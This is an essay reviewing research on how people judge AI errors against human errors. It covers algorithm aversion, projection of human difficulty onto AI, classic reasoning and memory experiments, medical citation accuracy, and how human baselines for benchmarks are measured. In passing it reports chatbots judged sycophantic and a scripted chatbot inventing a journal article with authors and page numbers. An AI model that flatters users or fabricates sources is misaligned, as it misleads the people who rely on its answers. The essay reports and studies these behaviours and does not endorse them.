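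When humans usually did the task, 55% of participants would recommend using the human again despite the errors, but only 11% would recommend the algorithm. When algorithms usually did it, 18% would recommend the human and 19% the algorithm. In a second scenario, about faulty loudspeakers, 31% would keep using the algorithm after it made errors, but only 7% would keep using the human.

That is a large effect for a few sentences of background. Some of it may be reasonable inference rather than prejudice in favour of the familiar, because ten years of widespread use is some evidence that a method works. People still rated the algorithm's errors as somewhat more serious even when it was the conventional method, so familiarity doesn't explain everything. But the effect does suggest that people may become more forgiving as AI becomes the usual way of doing something.

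Other recent results are mixed. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no evidence of aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions that came from humans or algorithms. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were dealing with bots. Giving people a little control may also reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, which seems inconsistent with insisting on perfection.

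### Easy questions and hard ones

A person who can solve a differential equation can surely add two small numbers, so someone who fails at the addition probably can't solve the equation either. If users apply the same reasoning to an AI system, each success on a hard task makes them expect more of it on simple ones, and one simple mistake can make them doubt everything else it does. ChatGPT, for example, passed an operations course from a business degree but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

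Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems people found hard than on the ones they found easy, but on the easy ones it did worse than people.

Other participants predicted how a randomly chosen person (222 participants) or ChatGPT (911) would do on a problem. They expected both to do worse on problems that were hard for humans. The link with difficulty was about half as strong for ChatGPT as for a person, but for ChatGPT it should have been roughly zero. Participants then saw the result on a different problem and revised their prediction. They lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem and gained more after a success on a hard one. On the podcast Colloquy, one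 of the researchers said that people's expectations of other people were fairly accurate. People learn this reasoning by judging other people, and it works well for that purpose.

Projection can also lead people to use AI too much. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and showed them whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box".

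This mistake did little harm. For ten problems of each type, the best policy would get about 14.4 right on average, using the AI for everything about 13.2, and using humans for everything only 10.1. In this case, refusing the AI because it fails at easy things would have been much worse than trusting it too much.

A field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes a person might make, like explaining where to put a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, like recommending a brand of baby food in answer to the same question. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Of those who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles,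 compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Yet Dewey's answers were helpful about 95% of the time, according to the interview on Colloquy.

People aren't necessarily foolish to be put off by a strange mistake. Those judging Dewey had seen only a few of its conversations, all of them failures, and could not know its overall record. But they judged the chatbot more harshly when an equally useless answer was less like a human error, which is the same habit that the mathematics experiments found.

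In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the same habit across a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question and then estimated again. The researchers used the resulting 18,972 judgements to train a program to predict when people would change their minds. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people were unlikely to change their view of whether a model could answer a complex chemistry question after it got a basic question about colour right, but more likely to do so after it got the colour question wrong.

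Vafa and colleagues show how this can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model handle multivariable calculus will assume that it can do single-variable calculus too, and if a third of their questions are about that, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who realises that the first model can do only arithmetic will get no wrong answers from it.

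Researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who wanted to be 99% sure. The scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, though, so this is weak evidence that larger models mislead cautious users more. All eight models are also out of date.

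People may misjudge an AI system's choices as well as its abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

Projection suggests that people should forgive a machine for missing what they would have missed themselves. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested whether they do. Thirty-three participants watched image sequences taken near railway tracks, in which red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had made the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

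The average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. An understandable miss lowered the rating by 28.8 points, and an obvious one lowered it by only 12.3 more. Even when the people it missed were barely visible, ratings were still only about 70. Participants cared whether a person would have made the same mistake, but they cared much more whether the AI made one at all.

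They also marked the AI down for failing to judge danger, even though Müller had explained that it could only detect people. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, its rating was 36.3 if the person was on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks.

This is good evidence that people want a safety system to be perfect, as we would expect when a miss could kill somebody. But it doesn't show that they are stricter with machines than with humans, because nobody rated a human lookout who had missed the same people.

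### Overrating human judgement

Participants who made the airline predictions without having seen any expected to get 16.7 of the 50 states exactly right, but they got 2.2. They overestimated themselves more than sevenfold and the model about fivefold. At least some of what looks like a special demand on machines may just be ignorance of how hard the task is.

People who overrate their own judgement can appear prejudiced against algorithms. Logg and colleagues note that people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, though going halfway would generally make them more accurate. A manager who ignores a computer's forecast might have ignored a colleague's too. Logg and colleagues therefore compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, rather than only with the participants' own opinions.

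How easy a task seems also affects whether people choose a model over their own judgment. In one study with business students, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and paid the rest by stricter rules. The generous rule made people more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) but not significantly more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. If this holds more widely, people will be most reluctant to hand over tasks they find easy, whether or not they are good at them.

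People also overestimate how well they understand one another. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner argue that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when both are equally opaque to them. We assume that other people make decisions much as we would, and we are less ready to assume this of an algorithm. But people can be wrong even about their own reasons. Those in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made, so their accounts of themselves would be an unreliable guide to anyone else's reasons. A patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis over a computer's because it seems easier to understand, without understanding how either was reached.

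*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tended to overestimate how well AI agents performed relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't.

### Trusting fluent chatbots

Unlike the statistical models in the older experiments, a chatbot explains itself, answers objections and rarely sounds unsure. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked people to decide about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. They also judged the chatbots more sycophantic (readier to flatter or agree), but evidently didn't think this made them untrustworthy.

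The chatbots stated more facts and more often justified their recommendations. As with the physicians who typed short replies on Reddit, the humans may have been rated lower partly because they made less effort. Despite the praise for the chatbots, donations were much the same whether people had talked to a chatbot, a person or nobody. Maier and colleagues therefore show that people think highly of a chatbot's advice, but not that they follow it too readily.

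People use chatbots more readily than they realise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants predicted that they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they had the chance. About 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. They may have used it because it was convenient or already open, rather than because they distrusted their own answers. Still, their behaviour is evidence against a general aversion to machines.

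People may trust a machine more when it seems human. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues argue that people readily see a mind in a chatbot, which can motivate students to learn but also lead them to trust what it writes too much. Research that Yasseri and colleagues review suggests that human-like design affects how competent and trustworthy a machine seems. The participants who gave every mathematics problem to an AI with a name are a small example of the risk of trusting a machine too much.

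Over-trust and algorithm aversion may have the same cause. People turn against an algorithm when they see it make a mistake, and a chatbot's mistakes are often hard to see. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 participants a scripted conversation in which a chatbot cites a nonexistent article on mindfulness, with authors, journal and page numbers. The user in the script finds out only because she looks it up. Someone who never checks could keep believing that the chatbot is nearly perfect, then lose faith in it after an obvious mistake, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

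## How often people err in reasoning and recall

Many mistakes in reasoning and memory go unnoticed because people rarely check them against a known answer. Psychologists have done so since the 1960s and have found short problems that most adults get wrong, although rewording a problem can multiply the number who get it right. Memory is more accurate than its reputation suggests, at least when people describe their own experiences and nobody tries to mislead them.

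### Puzzles of logic and probability

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known of these problems, the selection task. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to choose only the cards that could show whether the claim is true.

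The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would disprove the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 can't disprove it, because the claim allows a consonant to be paired with an even number. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only five of the first 128 students got this right and 46% chose A and 4. Even after turning over the 7 and finding an A, some of Wason's participants maintained that there had been no need to turn it.

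In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) pooled 228 experiments. With abstract rules like the one about vowels, 19% of participants chose correctly. With everyday rules, such as one about how someone travels to each destination, 29% did, and with social rules about what people are allowed to do, 64% did. Suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards stand for four customers: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 22 and one aged 16. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the A and 7 cards.

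These percentages are somewhat too high because they exclude participants who made any selection other than the four most commonly reported. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants chose correctly, which is 9% of those who made one of the four selections but only 6% of all participants. The social version also changes the task, since participants accept the rule and look for people who might be breaking it, whereas in the abstract version they test whether the rule is true. Familiar content may therefore explain only part of the increase from 19% to 64%.

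People's existing beliefs can interfere with their logic. For example, the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive." If cigarettes were the only addictive things, and the cheap brands were not addictive, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

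Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people problems of this kind in 1983. Participants accepted 71% of the believable invalid conclusions but only 10% of the unbelievable ones. For valid conclusions, the figures were 89% and 56%. The same people could therefore seem good or bad at logic depending on what the argument was about.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who did most to establish the study of such errors, invented a problem about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement.

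About 80–90% of their participants chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If there were a 5% chance that Linda worked as a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she would be an active feminist if she did, the chance of both would be 4%. Bruckmaier and colleagues gave a version with three statements to rank, which made guessing harder, to 2,643 students aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg. Only 16% got it right, and 14% of the same students solved the card problem.

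Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems describes two hospitals, a larger one with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15. The original participants had to say which hospital would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Most expected no difference, but the answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. With 15 births, more than 60% means at least ten boys, which should happen on about 15% of days, or 55 days a year. With 45 births, it means at least 28 boys, which should happen on about 7% of days, or 25 days a year.

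Ten per cent of the Luxembourg students solved the hospital problem. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that the figure in other studies ranges from 0% to 85%, depending on the participants and on details such as how much the hospitals differ in size. Someone could therefore choose a study that makes people look either very poor or fairly competent at statistics.

The cognitive reflection test has a firmer estimate. It consists of three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer:

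- A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?
- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long would 100 machines need to make 100?
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. When did it cover half the lake?

The correct answers are 5 cents, 5 minutes and 47 days, but the tempting ones are 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not $1.10. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same time. The lily pads double in area every day, so they cover half the lake on day 47, one day before they cover all of it.

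*Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) combined 118 studies covering 44,558 participants from 21 countries. Only 32% of participants solved the bat-and-ball problem, and 48% solved the lily-pad problem. On the whole test, 38% got none of the questions right and 18% got all of them right. Students did better than other people. The answers are easy to find online, so some participants in the online studies may have already known them.

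### What a positive test means

The breast cancer screening problem has the most obvious practical importance. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* gives the usual figures. Of the women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman who has breast cancer and 9.6% for a woman who doesn't. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have breast cancer?

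Many people assume that the answer must be close to 80%. But 80% is the chance that a woman with cancer gets a positive result, and the question asks for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Converting one into the other requires Bayes' theorem, which divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 0.078

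True positives make up 0.8% of women screened. False positives make up about 9.5%, because a small error rate applies to the 99% who are healthy. Therefore, only about 8% of women who test positive have cancer.

The same problem is easier when it is stated in numbers of women, which psychologists call natural frequencies. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* starts with 10,000 women who attend screening. Of these, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, which is again about 8%.

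In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the research on this change of format. On average, 4% of participants solved such problems when the figures were given as probabilities, and 24% did when they were given as natural frequencies. About three-quarters of participants therefore still got the easier version wrong.

Even people with medical training often get Bayesian problems wrong. The medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* solved 7% of the problems stated as probabilities and 45% of those stated as natural frequencies. On one of the four problems, the change of format raised the share of correct answers from 1% to 59%. In a newer trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, medical and psychology students did better with natural frequencies (36.2% correct)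 than with odds and likelihood ratios (21.6%), another way of expressing the same information. The psychology students, analysed separately, showed no clear benefit from natural frequencies.

Natural frequencies also don't help everyone equally. Chapman and Liu tested 342 college students in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009) and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. The teenagers in Bruckmaier and colleagues' study answered a similar question about an HIV test. Only 2% solved it when it was stated in probabilities, even with a tree diagram, and natural frequencies raised this to 10% or 11%.

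### Rules that people already know

All these problems require some insight or calculation, so people might get them wrong without being generally careless about rules. Adults also misapply rules they can state, which is more surprising. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the psychologist Gary Lupyan found that some educated adults classify 798 as an odd number, even with unlimited time. Some also deny that a figure with three unequal sides is a triangle, though they know that any closed figure with three straight sides is one.

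Lupyan thinks people make these errors because they can't ignore features that the rule tells them to ignore. Only the last digit decides whether a number is even, but the odd digits 7 and 9 make 798 seem less even. A sizeable minority of participants thought that 400 was more even than 798. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes a similar result for judgments about grandmothers. Participants imagined a contest open to any grandmother, in which every entrant had an equal chance. They tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

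According to Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), both Americans and Indians made these errors, as did adults of different ages and levels of schooling. Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’* reports 1,117 participants across 13 variations of the experiment. Most came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

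Many people also misclassify zero, which is even because dividing it by two leaves no remainder. *The numerology of gender* reports that, of 203 people asked on the same website, 39% called zero even, 59% said it was neither odd nor even, and 2% called it odd. The people who misjudged 798 knew the rule and failed to apply it, whereas those who were wrong about zero may never have worked out what the rule implies for it.

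### False memories and accurate ones

Memory researchers have also found errors that most people don't expect of themselves. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott showed in 1995 that people easily remember a word they never heard. They read out lists such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", in which every word was related to "sleep" but "sleep" itself was missing. When participants wrote down the words they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, although the researchers had told them not to guess.

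Some lists produce false memories much more often than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60% of participants recalled the missing word for the most effective lists, but only 10% did for the least effective, whose missing word was "king". The 55% therefore applies to a set of lists built to produce false memories, and does not show that people invent half of what they remember.

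Other people can also introduce errors into someone's memory. Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car accident in which the car had stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. Afterwards, the students answered questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing. They then had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair that differed only in the sign. When the question had mentioned the correct sign, 75% picked the right slide, but only 41% did when it had mentioned the wrong one, which is worse than guessing.

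Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. A witness who answers "yield sign" gives false testimony in any case, but psychologists disagree about whether the false information changes the original memory. Someone who never noticed the sign could have picked up the wrong one from the question. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza tested this in 1985 by leaving the misleading item out of the final choice, so a participant who had seen a hammer and later read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. Misled participants did about as well as the others, so the original memory had often survived.

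People can also misremember their own decisions, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. In the first, in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had 120 people choose between photographs of faces, then sometimes switched the photographs. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion were counted. Some who missed the switch praised a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

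After so many experiments like these, memory researchers came to expect recall to be poor. In *The Truth Is Out There* (2020), Nicholas Diamond, Michael Armson and Brian Levine examined how often people misremember ordinary events when nobody is trying to trick them. They used two events that they could check, an audio-guided art tour that they had arranged and a mask-fitting procedure that hospital employees had to attend. Between two days and two years later, participants described everything they could remember.

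Between 93% and 95% of the remembered details that the researchers could verify were correct. Older people and people describing older events remembered fewer details, but those details were just as accurate. Diamond (2021) recounts in *How accurate is our memory?* that the team described the study to memory scientists and other academics, who predicted that over half the details would be wrong. The experts had apparently generalised from experiments designed to produce mistakes.

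The result doesn't contradict those experiments, since participants heard no leading questions and had no similar event to confuse with the real one. They also recalled, at best, about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. They were accurate partly because they could leave out whatever they no longer remembered.

Scholars make many mistakes about the publications they cite, even though they can reread them instead of relying on memory. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) reviewed studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources cited for them. They counted any claim attributed to a source as a quotation, whether or not it used the source's words, and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% were seriously wrong.

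An update by the same pair, Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, gave a much lower estimate. It covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, 8.0% seriously. The estimate fell because of a correction to the counting. Some studies had counted the references in a paper rather than the quotations, and authors often quote the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this in their original 28 studies, the old estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy since the 1980s.

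A minor error might be a reference to 42 patients when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, authors made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. Reviewers must use some judgement about what counts as an error, but their agreement was good in the studies that measured it. Error rates still varied a lot from study to study, and Baethge and Jergas's model predicts that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, an independent recalculation limited to original research papers, found a rate of 14.5%.

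### The rates side by side

Each percentage here is a share of the people tested, unless the table says otherwise.

| Task | Correct answer | Share correct | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection task with letters and numbers | A and 7 | 19% or less | Everyday rules raise it to 29% |
| Selection task with a social rule | The beer drinker and the 16-year-old | 64% or less | People look for rule-breakers instead of testing the rule |
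| Invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion | It doesn't follow | 29% of judgements | 90% when the conclusion is unbelievable |
| Linda | Bank teller | 10–20% originally, 16% in Luxembourg | Numerical estimates and counts of women raise it |
| Two hospitals | The smaller one | 10% in Luxembourg | Other studies range from 0% to 85% |
| Bat and ball | 5 cents | 32% | Students do better; payment makes no difference |
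| Lily pads | Day 47 | 48% | As for the bat and ball |
| Medical test in probabilities | About 8% in the screening example | 4% | Natural frequencies raise it to 24% |
| Is zero even, odd or neither? | Even | 39% | Not tested |
| Recalling a list of related words | Leave out the missing word | 45–60% of lists | Depends heavily on the list |
| Recognising a road sign after a misleading question | The sign in the original slide | 41% | 75% when the question mentions the correct sign |
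| Receiving the wrong photograph | Notice the switch | At most 26% of trials | More time to look helps a little |
| Describing a real event | Details match the event | 93–95% of checkable details | Age and delay reduce the number of details, not their accuracy |
| Citing a source in a medical paper | The source supports the claim | 83% of quotations | No improvement since the 1980s |

Averaging the figures in this table would not give a general rate of human error, because psychologists chose most of the reasoning problems knowing that people get them wrong, and Roediger and McDermott likewise chose lists that produce false memories. The tasks involving real events and medical papers are closer to what people do in ordinary life and at work, and participants were right far more often on those.

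### Whether the errors are really errors

Some critics think the figures exaggerate human irrationality even on the puzzles. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could never show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. He held that the rules of good reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound. If so, the competence behind those intuitions can't be faulty, and answers marked wrong must come from slips, a lack of mathematical training, or experimenters applying the wrong rule.

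Cohen's argument concerns what the errors reveal about human competence, and it does not change most of the measured error rates. Anyone can check, without a theory of rationality, that a 10-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more come to $1.20, not $1.10. People who answered 10 cents would presumably accept this correction, so they were wrong by their own considered judgement. Two-thirds of respondents gave the wrong price, even though their competence may be sound.

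The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised objections that do affect the percentages. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible outcome of Linda's life story. People might also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, since the other option says that she is. On either reading, the popular answer is reasonable, but it answers a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask.

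If so, a clearer question should reduce the error, and it does. Bruckmaier and colleagues cite a study in which the share of people making the mistake about Linda fell from 78% to 42% when they had to estimate the probabilities rather than rank the statements. It also helps to imagine 200 women who fit her description and count the bank tellers and feminist bank tellers among them. But 42% is still a large share, so the wording explains much of the error but not all of it, as with the medical test.

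Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offer a bolder defence of the usual answer to the card problem in *Optimal data selection*. They argue that people look for the most informative evidence rather than trying to disprove the rule by logic, and that the most common choices are rational by that standard. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people ill. They could sensibly talk to people who have eaten tripe (the A card) and ask people who are ill (the 4) what they ate. Questioning everyone who feels well (the 7) would waste time, because hardly any of them will have eaten tripe.

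This is a good account of how people might reason about the world, where most rules cover far more cases than anyone can check, but a less convincing defence of their answers to a question about four cards. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason also found in 1970 that when participants made a series of choices and saw the result of each, nearly all began by looking for confirming cases but soon recognised the value of possible counterexamples. This looks more like correcting a mistake than following the best strategy from the start.

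Keith Stanovich and Richard West approached the dispute by looking at who gets the answers right. They found that on many of these tasks, American students with higher scores on university entrance tests were more likely to give the textbook answer, and that people who did well on one task tended to do well on others. If wrong answers were only momentary slips, they should be spread more or less at random, and if the experimenters had the wrong rule, the most able participants shouldn't be the ones who follow it. Stanovich and West took their results as evidence that many of the errors are real and that some people are more prone to them than others.

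Bruckmaier and colleagues' results do not fit this view well. They measured how closely success on one puzzle was related to success on the others, using Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 for unrelated questions and near 1 for questions that measure the same thing. Alpha was 0.21 for all the puzzles together and −0.01 for the original versions alone, as if the few students who solved each one had done so at random. It was 0.30 for the easier versions, where students who were good at mathematics also had a much clearer advantage than on the originals.

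The two sets of findings may be compatible. If hardly anyone in a group can solve a problem, many of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, which don't predict success on other puzzles. Stanovich and West tested university students, who were more likely to work out the answers than 16-year-olds from both the academic and vocational tracks of Luxembourg's schools. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also cite evidence that adults with low scores on the cognitive reflection test are more likely to make the mistake about Linda. But a single puzzle is not a good measure of how well a person reasons in general.

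Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors well. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers made no difference to their performance on the cognitive reflection test. The evidence on education is mixed. Students outperform the general public on that test, but Lupyan found adults at every level of schooling who misjudged odd and even numbers, and medical students solved very few test problems in probabilities. Asking the question more clearly is often the easiest way to get better answers.

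### Human errors and hallucinations

Most comparisons between these figures and a language model's hallucination rate would be meaningless. A person who says the ball costs 10 cents has made a faulty inference, whereas a model that invents a court case has stated a false fact. People's 68% error rate on the bat-and-ball question therefore doesn't excuse a model that invents facts in 10% of its answers. The fair comparison is with the model's error rate on the same kind of question.

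Even for memory, an error rate depends on what researchers count. Diamond and colleagues found that 5–7% of verifiable details were wrong, but also that 76% of participants made at least one error. Both figures describe the same memories. If 6% of details are wrong and the errors are independent of one another, someone who gives 23 details has a 76% chance of making at least one mistake:

1 − 0.94²³ ≈ 0.76

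Researchers can also count hallucinations either as the share of a model's statements that are false or as the share of its answers that contain any false statement. If 6% of a person's statements are false and 76% of a model's answers contain a false statement, the model might look far worse even though the two could be equally accurate.

The error rate also depends on how often someone declines to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 47 right. The first is wrong in 20% of its answers and the second in 6%, but the first gives 33 more correct answers. Diamond's participants were more like the second model, because they described at most a quarter of what had happened. To compare a model with them, researchers would have to let the model leave things out and report how much it left out. If they made the model answer every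 question, they would have to require the same of people.

Comparisons can also be unfair when only one side faces questions designed to cause errors. Roediger and McDermott's participants recalled a missing word because it fitted the others so well, which resembles a model filling a gap with something plausible. But their 55% comes from lists made to produce that error, so comparing it with a model's error rate on everyday questions would be unfair to people. It would be equally unfair to the model to compare Diamond's 5–7% with its results on questions that researchers selected because models get them wrong. The misinformation effect has a closer parallel in chatbot use, when a user includes a false assumption in a question. Even then, a participant has to remember slides that are no longer visible, while a chatbot often has the relevant document in its context.

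Medical quotations offer the best match because authors and chatbots both make claims and name sources for them. At Baethge and Jergas's average rate, a paper with 40 such claims would contain about seven errors, three of them serious. Someone could check a chatbot's citations by the same rules and compare the two rates directly. But the reviews don't show how often human authors invent sources, so the 16.9% can't be compared with the share of a chatbot's references that don't exist. A chatbot that cited only real papers but misreported one in six of them would report its sources about as reliably as medical authors do.

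## How a human baseline is measured

Comparing people with a model on the same test requires giving the test to people, which most benchmark designers don't do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that reported a human baseline and 305 that didn't. Researchers who do collect one must decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, how long to give them, which questions to keep and how to combine their answers into one number. The last decision alone can change the baseline from 65% to 96% for the same set of answers.

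### Finding and preparing the participants

Researchers often test whoever is easiest to reach. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that this tends to mean graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks). Students and collaborators presumably raise the baseline on academic questions, because they have more schooling and test practice than a typical person, and experts raise it further.

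Clear instructions and practice usually raise people's scores, as clearer wording did for the medical test problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, wants to know how quickly people learn something new, so it gives no instructions and counts only a person's first attempt at each game. The foundation wouldn't base its scoring on the results of people who had played online because, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, some of them might have played anonymously before logging in. That would have made people look like faster learners than they are.

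People and models should also take the same version of a test, but sometimes they don't. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined what three companies had published about the safety tests of their new models. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemistry and biology tests. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest.

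On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, however, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one. The question sets differed slightly, but most of that gap is probably due to the format. The experts would presumably also have done better on the easier format, so their baseline was too low for a fair comparison with Gemini.

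A human baseline borrowed from an older study can be misleading if the AI's task differs from the original. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments adapted for AI agents, takes nearly all its human scores from published work. It acknowledges that the pictures in its visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs the original participants saw. People would probably score above the borrowed baseline on these pictures, so the comparison makes AI agents look better than it should. The paper describes plans to collect new data from people on all ten tasks.

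### Pay, time and tools

Paying people for correct answers should raise the baseline if it makes them try harder, though it made no difference on the cognitive reflection test. It can also backfire. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco on its newest puzzles, small games on a coloured grid. Players have to work out the controls, rules and even the goal for themselves. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some hurried through the games and abandoned the difficult ones to look for easier money.

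Short time limits lower the baseline, unless people give up before time runs out. ARC-AGI-3 players could spend 20 minutes on a game before anyone prompted them to finish, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Some of those players might have solved the game if they had kept going, so people could probably have solved a larger share of the games than they did.

Letting people use tools generally raises the human baseline. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 language tasks, let its human raters search the internet. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) barred human experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This kept the experts' work separate from that of the models they were competing with, but it may also have made them less effective than they are in their jobs, where many AI researchers now use such tools all the time.

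### Careless and AI-assisted participants

Crowdworkers earn more if they work faster, and some of them click through a test without reading it. Suppose attentive people get 80% of four-option questions right, but one participant in five answers at random and gets 25%. The average falls to 69%:

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25 = 69

A model that scores 75% would then beat the human baseline, although it does worse than anyone who is actually trying.

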